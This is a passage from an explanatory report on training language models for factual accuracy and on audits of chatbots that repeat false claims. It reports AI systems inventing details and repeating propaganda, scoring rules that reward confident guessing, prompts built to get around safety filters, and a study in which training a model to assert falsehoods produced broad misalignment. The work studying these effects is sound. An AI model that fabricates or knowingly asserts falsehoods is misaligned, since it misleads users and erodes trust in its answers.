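2. A language model splits each answer into short claims.
3. A checking program compares every claim with a trusted document and deletes those that the document doesn't support.
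4. Another language model joins the remaining claims into a new answer. If no claims remain, a standard refusal takes the answer's place.
5. The developer trains the original model to reproduce the new answers.

The training loss is −log p(new answer), much as in pretraining. This loss doesn't include the deleted claims, so the model gets no direct signal that they were wrong.

Preference training uses the bad answers too. The model writes two answers to the same question, a checker counts the share of true claims in each, and the answer with the higher share counts as better. A common version, direct preference optimization, then lowers

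−log σ(β · [log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))]).

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the bracket is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the penalty falls to 0.22 (with β = 1). The formula only compares the two answers with each other. If both repeat the coughing myth, training still favours the one with fewer other mistakes, and may also make the model more likely to repeat the myth.

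A third method rewards "I don't know" over a wrong guess. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that could also serve as a training reward: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of L points for an error. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) · L

points from answering. This is more than 0, the score for declining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

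| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |

The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, a slip that the journal version corrects to 3.

Most tests today work as in the first row, which can make a worse model look better. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

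They also stated the scoring rule in the question when testing Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At error penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A safeguard improved their scores at every penalty. Each model answered twice and, when errors were penalized, declined if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the same safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

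### Training a model to decline

Developers can build such a rule into reinforcement learning. In a common form, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a two-level reward, which treats "I don't know" as an error, with a three-level one. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers.

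| Answer | Two-level reward | Distance from average | Three-level reward | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.50 | 1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.50 | −1 | −0.75 |

With two levels, training discourages declining as strongly as guessing wrong. With three, it encourages declining on this question.

*KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with the three-level reward often learn early in training to decline every question. Every answer in a group then earns the same reward, so none is above average and the model stops learning. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the reward to each question. If the model has an estimated chance p of getting a question right, declining earns 1 − p, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1. When p = 0.8, declining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average. A further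 term lowers the reward for declining if the model starts to decline too often.

These rewards can make a model decline many more questions. Qwen3-8B rarely declined before the training in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5% of those in a difficult science test. Most were questions it would otherwise have got wrong, but its accuracy also fell, by less than 15% of its earlier level. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can control this trade-off by adjusting the size of the reward, and that larger models lose less accuracy.

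Recent models still rarely express doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong.

Rewards for declining to answer mainly address invented details, where the model's uncertainty is a useful guide. But a model can assign a high probability to a well-learned myth. If it assigns 95% to the coughing myth, answering looks worthwhile even with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer. The reward discourages the myth only if the training questions include it, or something close to it, with the right answer.

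### Facts that are new to the model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on true answers can make it less accurate if it couldn't already give those answers.

The researchers used a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had only been pretrained. To test which facts it could already recall, they put each question to it in ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then trained copies of the model on equally large sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

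The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the training set, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and its accuracy on the test questions peaked. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts. The table shows what happened when all the training facts were of one kind.

| Training facts | Test accuracy at the best point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
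|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last column covers test questions that the model always answered correctly before this training. Training it on facts that were true but new to it made it get nearly half of these questions wrong. Facts that it had only sometimes got right made the best training material, perhaps because they strengthened its recall of what it had partly learned.

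A simple formula describes most of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, as shares of the training set. With half of each, accuracy is about 40.6% once the model has learned only the known facts, and 36.4% once it has learned them all.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions two explanations from earlier work for these hallucinations. The model may learn to give specific answers to unfamiliar questions because the training examples always did. Or the training may make the new answers more likely even in unrelated contexts. If the first explanation is right, training the model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions should help.

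Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping early or removing the unknown facts, which barely reduced accuracy at the best stopping point. Neither remedy adds the new facts to the model. The effect may usually be smaller, because developers rarely make 50 passes through their data and the experiment used one older model giving short answers. Still, a developer who adds verified answers on obscure medical topics should also test the model on questions it answered correctly before.

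### Text that the model judges to be true

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* extends this finding to longer answers. The researchers trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. They compared training on Wikipedia text with training on text the models had written themselves.

They also compared two ways of filtering the models' own text. One kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. The other used a truth probe, which estimates whether a claim is true based on the model's internal state. They trained each probe on a separate set of 151 to 250 people, plots or terms, with Wikipedia as the reference. In each comparison, they gave the training answers the same number of claims, because shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors. The table shows the results for biographies by Mistral-7B.

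| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| The model's own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| The model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

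Training on the model's own text worked better than training on Wikipedia's. Selecting text with the probe worked better than selecting it by checking against Wikipedia, although the text the probe selected contained more errors. The ranking was the same for all three models and all three subjects. The probe's advantage over the Wikipedia check ranged from a negligible 0.1 percentage points to 7.9.

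Much of the gain came from the model writing less. An average biography went from roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims to 8 supported and between 2 and 3 unsupported ones, and the model refused nearly a third of the requests. Keeping claims at random was enough to raise the supported share from 29.6% to 53.4%. Claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia check accepted, and a general claim such as "She was a scientist" is less likely to be wrong than one that gives a date and a university.

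The researchers think Wikipedia text did worse because it contained more claims unfamiliar to the models, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' results. The probe's advantage was generally largest for subjects that rarely appear on the web.

This method is weak against misinformation because a probe that relies on the model's internal state may label a falsehood true if the model has learned it. Slocum and colleagues' truth probe, for instance, labelled most of their planted falsehoods true. A model that has learned the coughing myth may repeat it in its own training text, and if the probe labels it true, training would reinforce it. The tests in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* would probably not reveal this problem, because few popular myths concern film plots or the definitions of medical terms.

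The researchers are also concerned about bias, because a model that knows less about people of a certain gender or race may learn to refuse requests for their biographies more often.

A developer could keep only the claims that pass both checks. The study tried this on Wikipedia text, where it helped in most cases, but did not try it on the models' own text. Claims that the probe accepts but the reference rejects would also be worth reviewing, since they are likely to include the model's misconceptions.

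### Rewarding agreement between rewordings

None of these methods directly requires a model to give the same answer to every wording of a question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* adds that requirement to reinforcement learning. A language model writes six rewordings of each question, and the model in training gives four answers to each. Every answer earns a reward for its similarity to the answers to the other rewordings:

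agreement reward = average similarity to answers to the other five rewordings.

The researchers measured similarity by counting shared words. To save computing power, they compared each answer with only three others. When a correct answer was available, they added a second, equally weighted reward for matching it. They tested the rewards separately on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters that looked up Wikipedia passages to answer trivia questions.

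| Reward | Accuracy | Agreement between answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Truth only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

With both rewards, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 56% to 77% in accuracy and from 77.8% to 91.3% in agreement. The researchers rewarded agreement alone on two sets of open-ended questions. On one set, agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and accuracy from 74% to 78%. On the other, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

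Surprisingly, agreement alone made the trivia answers more accurate. The researchers suggest that correct answers recur across different wordings and search results, while invented ones vary. This resembles the majority voting that Zhang and colleagues found in chess, and it also fails when the majority is wrong.

As a simplified example, suppose that in a share q of its answers, a model without web search says that coughing can stop a heart attack, and in the rest it denies this. If the reward for an answer is the share of other answers that match it, the myth gets a reward of q and the truth gets 1 − q. At q = 0.6, the myth gets the higher reward, so training makes it more common. That widens the gap, and the process continues until the model repeats the myth every time. At q = 0.4, the same process would have removed the myth. Rewarding agreement alone therefore leads the model to always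 give whichever answer was more common at the start.

Adding a reward of γ for the correct answer changes the outcome if

1 − q + γ > q, or γ > 2q − 1.

At q = 0.6, any value above 0.2 is enough. With equal weights, γ is 1 and the correct answer always receives more reward, as long as the model gives it at least occasionally, because training can't reward an answer the model never gives.

The researchers acknowledge that their method can produce consistent but wrong answers. They argue that this is still better than being wrong unpredictably. For misinformation, consistent errors may be worse, because a user who asks twice can notice an inconsistent falsehood, and a test such as semantic entropy can detect it. The researchers also point out that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

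### Training on difficult rewordings

Yu and colleagues tried a simpler approach in *Hallucination-R1*. They used ordinary finetuning to train Qwen3-8B on the difficult rewordings their small model had written. To test this approach, they had several models write eight new rewordings of each question and discarded those that changed the meaning. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3's rewordings.

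| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Right on every rewording | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| SimpleQuestions | Right on at least one | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| PopQA | Right on every rewording | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| PopQA | Right on at least one | 26.5% | 24.5% |

On SimpleQuestions, the source of the training data, the share of questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong fell from 36.3% to 17.6%. As the model became more consistent, the share it always got right rose by about two thirds of that decrease. The share it always got wrong rose by the other third, even though the training data contained correct answers.

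Yu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly stabilised knowledge the model already had. They call the experiment preliminary. The main results also lack a comparison with a model trained on ordinary rewordings, so it is unclear how much the difficult rewordings contributed.

### Training that contradicts what a model has learned

All these methods can go wrong if the developer's "correct" answer is false, or if the model has learned the opposite too firmly. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that such training can affect much more than the answer being trained.

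Earlier research showed that training a model on harmful advice in one area, such as medicine, can make it give hostile or dangerous answers in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether harmless falsehoods could have the same effect. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong trivia answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one places it afloat in the Gulf of Mexico.

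They then asked the trained models unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics and more than 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics. In all four subjects, the lower the probability the original model had given the training answers, the more misaligned it became. The models mostly kept their general abilities. They wrote wrong answers but still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

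Few developers would train a model on absurd arithmetic, so in a second experiment the researchers changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts, mostly drawn from news events, for which the model clearly preferred the true version. For each fact, they created two sets of training answers with the same false claim. For the first set, they instructed the model to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training.

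The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Within that version, misalignment correlated closely with how strongly a truth probe still favoured the true fact after training (0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from the conflict between what a model states and what it still represents as true.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. In the first experiment, absurd answers differ from mild ones in other ways besides how strongly the model rejects them. A model trained on the absurd answers may have learned to imitate a dishonest or careless author, as in Joshi and colleagues' persona theory. The experiments also covered only Qwen and Gemma models and one lightweight form of finetuning.

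Ordinary filters would have missed nearly all of the false answers. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any set of false answers about a single fact, and a language model used to detect harmful content flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

Every claim the model learned to assert was false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update can be indistinguishable from a false one to a model if it contradicts what the model has learned, but they didn't test whether correcting a firmly held myth has similar side effects. If it does, a bare instruction to deny the coughing myth would be riskier than answers explaining that a heart attack usually comes from a blocked artery, which coughing can't clear.

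### What post-training can and can't repair

How much post-training can do depends largely on whether the pretrained model ever gives the correct answer. A developer can estimate this with Gekhman and colleagues' procedure by asking the model a question in several prompts and sampling many answers. For the coughing myth, an open question such as "What should I do if I have a heart attack while alone?" works better than a yes-or-no question, which a model can get right by guessing.

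| Correct answers from the pretrained model | What post-training can do | What the pretraining text has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Make the answer stable across wordings | Little more |
| Sometimes | Reward the truth over the myth | Enough true text to keep the correct answer available |
| Never | Teach the model to decline, or add the fact at some risk to others | The missing true pages |

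The middle row probably describes many popular myths, because the web contains both the myth and its correction. Removing every false page may be unnecessary for them, but removing the corrections along with the myths could move a question into the bottom row. Tian and Rizoiu's results are consistent with this, since correction worked much better on a model that had seen true statements alongside the false ones.

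Post-training is also limited to the errors that a developer thinks to look for. Correction pairs, for example, start from claims that fact-checkers have already rejected. Some of the benefit may spread to similar questions. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B only on plot summaries, the share of supported claims in its biographies still rose from 29.6% to 68.6%. But it also refused 44.5% of the requests, so part of the effect was to make it answer less often. For a myth that nobody has listed, the answer may still depend on the balance of true and false pages in the pretraining text.

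## What audits of deployed chatbots find

Auditors test deployed chatbots by asking questions that a user might ask and checking the answers against known facts.

### Propaganda stories in six chatbots

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an audit by the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and catalogues false claims. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One was that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one that asked whether the event had happened and a leading one that assumed it had. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and collected 180 answers.

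NPR graded the answers using NewsGuard's fact checks. An answer counted as a debunk if it rejected the story at the start, assessed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. It was a complete failure if it did none of these, and muddled if it did only some. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six pointed out that the premise was faulty.

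Some of the other answers included useful warnings where users might miss them. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. For this comparison, it counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if the answer didn't challenge the story at all, and a page of search results as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The standard is generous to search engines, because a page passes if it has one good link, which the user may never open. But Yandex may have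 raised the search engines' average failure rate, since some of the stories came from Russia.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the search results themselves. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, so repeating the same questions would no longer test the product fairly.

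Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave users helpful context and links.

### New claims and fake pictures

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial of chatbots in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok. They asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

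Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or videos. ChatGPT, for example, mistook a video game clip for real footage of Israel's missile defences. Grok made 23 of the 33 errors, some of which other models also made. ChatGPT made nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, made seven.

Publishing a fact check often helped. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected itself. But in five cases at least one model repeated its error, and Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, only to claim wrongly that he wasn't the mayor.

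The two audits differ in almost every part of their design:

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six chatbots with web search, questioned by hand | Five models, through the channel for software developers |
| **Claims** | Stories spread by states, up to seven months old | Claims that Full Fact was about to debunk, mostly about images |
| **Questions** | Half neutral, half leading | All neutral |
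| **Graders** | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks | Full Fact |
| **Result** | About three quarters debunked | 39 major errors, total number of questions not given |

Full Fact probably got worse results mainly because it asked about more recent claims. Question design can't explain the difference, because NPR's leading questions should have made its test harder. NewsGuard had already written fact checks of its 15 stories, and other outlets had had time to report on many of them. Full Fact asked its first round of questions before its own correction existed, and the later improvement suggests that this made a difference.

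Images and videos add a separate difficulty. OpenAI pointed out that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files. A model that can't see a video has to rely on what others have written about it, or guess. ChatGPT claimed that footage of a fire in Glasgow matched a video of a named street in Tel Aviv, first posted on a particular date in 2024. It seems more likely that ChatGPT invented this than that it repeated an existing myth.

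Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel few people use, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online. Full Fact does not say how many answers were correct, so the audits don't show how far apart the error rates are.

### NewsGuard's series

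NewsGuard has repeated its own audit since 2024, first monthly and later quarterly. *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the method. NewsGuard's analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts for each, so each chatbot receives 30 prompts. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally ("innocent user"), one assumes that it is true ("leading prompt"), and one tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation ("malign actor"). The analysts sort the answers into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a warning to be careful counts as misinformation.

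According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The increase looks smaller when compared with the 2024 launch edition, in which 90 of 300 answers (30%) contained misinformation, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*.

| Edition | Misinformation | No answer | Debunked |
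|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Chatbots thus both repeated and debunked more false claims in August 2025 than a year earlier, because they had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that if non-responses count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year. Whether this is progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, the August 2025 results are better than those of August 2024 only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.8 points.

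NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate for 11 chatbots fell again, to just over 28%, in January 2026. But each edition uses ten new claims, too few to ensure that one set is as hard as the next. The fall from 30% to 18% between two editions in 2024 suggests how much the rate can vary with the choice of claims.

The scores of individual chatbots are even less certain. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025 they ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT at 40%. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Claude gave three false answers, Gemini five, ChatGPT 12 and Pi 17. Three prompts test each claim, so getting a single claim wrong can add ten percentage points to a chatbot's score.

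An overall rate of 35% also doesn't mean that an ordinary user gets a false answer a third of the time. A chatbot that debunked every neutral and leading question but wrote whatever the malign actor wanted would score 33%. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign-actor prompts on the grounds that some people use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or produce propaganda. That is a good reason to test them, but a separate rate for each kind of prompt would be more informative than the average. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* describes a NewsGuard audit that did separate them, in which Mistral's Le Chat handled neutral questions about the Iran war much better than leading or malicious ones.

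NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It sells data that AI developers use to improve their models, and it runs NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that draws only on sites the company rates as reliable. It promotes this chatbot by citing competitors' 35% failure rate.

### An attempt to replicate NewsGuard's findings

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found a much lower rate. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

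In April 2025, researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine, and five concerned obscure claims found only on Pravda sites. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and graded the 416 answers by hand. Twenty-one answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Repeated answers to the same question disagreed about 17% of the time for Gemini and 3–4% for the others.

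Part of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from the questions, since Alyukov and colleagues used no leading or malicious prompts. Timing may also have helped the chatbots, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test about a month after NewsGuard publicly debunked the claims in five of their 13 questions. NewsGuard argues that later replications give different results because chatbots begin to cite new fact checks, and Full Fact's trial supports this.

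The two sides also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard suspects "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that chatbots absorb their claims. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain most of the errors. Chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers, all about NewsGuard's claims or the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, such links should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

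The two explanations can both be true. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material on many subjects, whether or not other media cover them.

### Sources in election answers

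Audits of election answers often grade the sources as well as the facts. In *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reports how experts judged 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts about news and current affairs. It concluded that 90% of the answers about elections had a material flaw, which could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet.

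The share with a factual error was much lower, at nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). News Times (2026) reports that the chatbots cited state-controlled media 35% of the time in foreign policy answers, and that ChatGPT did so 51% of the time. Such citations aren't always a fault, since a Chinese state newspaper is a good source for what the Chinese government says, though a poor one for whether it is true. NPR found that chatbots and search engines mostly led users to state media at similar rates.

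For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the American midterm elections of November 2026. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with the searches and sources behind them. Almost a fifth of the pages that GPT cited were candidates' own websites, and about a quarter were government sites. Claude almost never cited either kind and relied mainly on news sites. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day.

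Miyazaki and Thompson traced the chatbots' sources but didn't grade the answers, so their figures don't show whether campaign sites led to more errors. The figures do show that two chatbots can give a voter different facts without either having learned anything false, since one may draw on the candidate's list of promises and the other on a newspaper's account of the polls.

Most auditors use fresh accounts, whereas a real user's chatbot may remember earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton test of the effect of memory. Just before the midterms, 160 users in five states asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice in each setting let the researchers subtract the variation that occurs anyway. Memory moved the answers slightly towards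 the user's own party, adding a difference in slant of about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured slant, not accuracy, but the small effect suggests that fresh accounts are not badly misleading.

### Training or search?

NewsGuard's explanations show how easily training and search get mixed up. The company writes that the Pravda network has been "infecting the AI models" with millions of articles, which sounds as if the articles had entered the training text, but it attributes the rise in false answers to real-time web search. As with bixonimania, an audit of a product with search can't establish whether training or search is responsible. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that each chatbot in their test determined whether to search.

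A chatbot's citations are only partial evidence of where its answer came from. In another test, NewsGuard asked about an online petition against Taiwan's president, and Copilot repeated a false figure of eight million signatures. It cited a December 2025 article on AmigoNews, a site that the French government has linked to Chinese state media employees. The error very probably came from that article, but a chatbot can also answer from what it learned in training and then find a page that agrees. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

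The age of a claim can help identify where a chatbot's answer came from. A model can't have learned a story that first appeared after its training text ended, and all 15 of NPR's stories were less than eight months old. The good results in that audit are therefore little evidence of how well developers had filtered the training text. They may mostly reflect the quality of the search results and the model's ability to judge them.

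Training text may still matter for such stories. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. Wack has also found that AI tools make more errors when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as the data void theory predicts.

A tester could separate the two causes by asking the same version of a model the same questions with search on and off. The questions should cover both old myths and recent claims, in several wordings, and the tester should ask each one several times. The coughing myth is old enough to be in any model's training text, so the results for it might look like this:

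| Search off | Search on | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the myth | Repeats the myth | A page found by the search misled the model |
| Repeats the myth | Rejects the myth | The model learned the myth, and a page corrected it |
| Repeats the myth | Repeats the myth | The model learned the myth, and the search didn't help or made it worse |

In the last case, the tester could save the pages that the search found, remove those that repeat the myth, and run the model a third time with the rest. If the model now rejects the myth, the false pages contributed to the error. If it still repeats the myth, it is probably relying on what it learned in training.

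Comparing only the overall error rates would hide much of this. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a model gets 80 wrong only with search off and 60 wrong only with search on. The error rate falls by

(80 − 60) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points

with search, although search has introduced errors in 6% of the answers. A developer would want to fix those 60 by changing which pages the search can return, and the other 80 by changing the model's training.

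Comparing a chatbot's answers with and without search has limits. A wrong answer without search may be a guess rather than a falsehood the model learned, though a guess is more likely to change when the tester repeats the question. A developer may also have trained the model to rely on search, in which case switching search off would make the model seem less knowledgeable than it is in normal use. Companies can run such tests on their own products more easily than outsiders, who often can't control the search or see every page it returns.

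### Developers' own scores

Some developers already publish error rates with and without search. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites OpenAI figures showing that the error rate of its reasoning models fell from 16.8% for GPT-5 to 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's rate was even lower with web browsing. NewsGuard's view that search spreads falsehoods could still be right, because search can help with most questions and do harm on topics that propagandists have targeted.

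The blog post *GPT-6 Astra Review* gives a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, down from 12.2% for the older model. The older model's rate is higher than GPT-5.2's, so the blog post's figures probably come from a different test than GPT-5.2's. The only hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses cases that users had flagged. If those users were complaining about the older model's answers, the test puts that model at a disadvantage, much as the selection of questions for TruthfulQA disadvantaged GPT-3.

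OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives the model's highest scores at any level of effort, according to a disclaimer reported by Fortune (2026), so a user who leaves the settings alone may see more errors. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI does not always explain properly in the system card how it ran its tests.

Anthropic has published results that are closer to the questions in NPR's audit. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises them for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that newer ones have since replaced. Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. On a test of factual knowledge in several languages, it gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time and responded that it was unsure 55.2% of the time. It answered about a third of the questions correctly,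 so its low error rate depends heavily on how often it declined to answer.

These scores don't distinguish learned myths from invented details. They are also weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles false claims from the past few weeks or fake images, or whether its answer stays the same when a question is reworded. A developer could partly fill this gap by reporting separate error rates for old myths and new claims, each with search on and off.

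## Audits of bias in filters and in trained models

Filtering changes which writers and opinions a model learns from, even when nobody intends it to. Auditors look for these side effects by comparing the text a filter keeps with the text it discards, or by testing the finished model for political slant. They can usually find an imbalance more easily than they can explain it.

### Whose writing passes a quality filter

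Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and used it to score articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They then matched the schools' locations with census data. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average.

Each effect is modest. The average score rises by about one percentage point when local home values double, or when the share of adults with a degree is 17 points higher. Combined, the effects imply a gap of about 12 points between a school in a fully rural county, where 20% of adults have a degree, and one in a fully urban county, where 60% do, homes cost four times as much and the school has four times as many students. Many rural papers still outscore urban ones, because together these factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

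The filter also gave higher scores to schools in Democratic-leaning counties, though possibly only because these counties tend to be urban and educated. These preferences did not improve accuracy, since the filter's scores don't track the reliability of news sources.

### Who disappears along with harmful text

Developers also filter out hate speech, pornography and insults. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025, later published at AAAI 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and identified eight filtering strategies, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and blocklists of websites. Developers have become less open about these choices, and the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, don't describe any such strategies.

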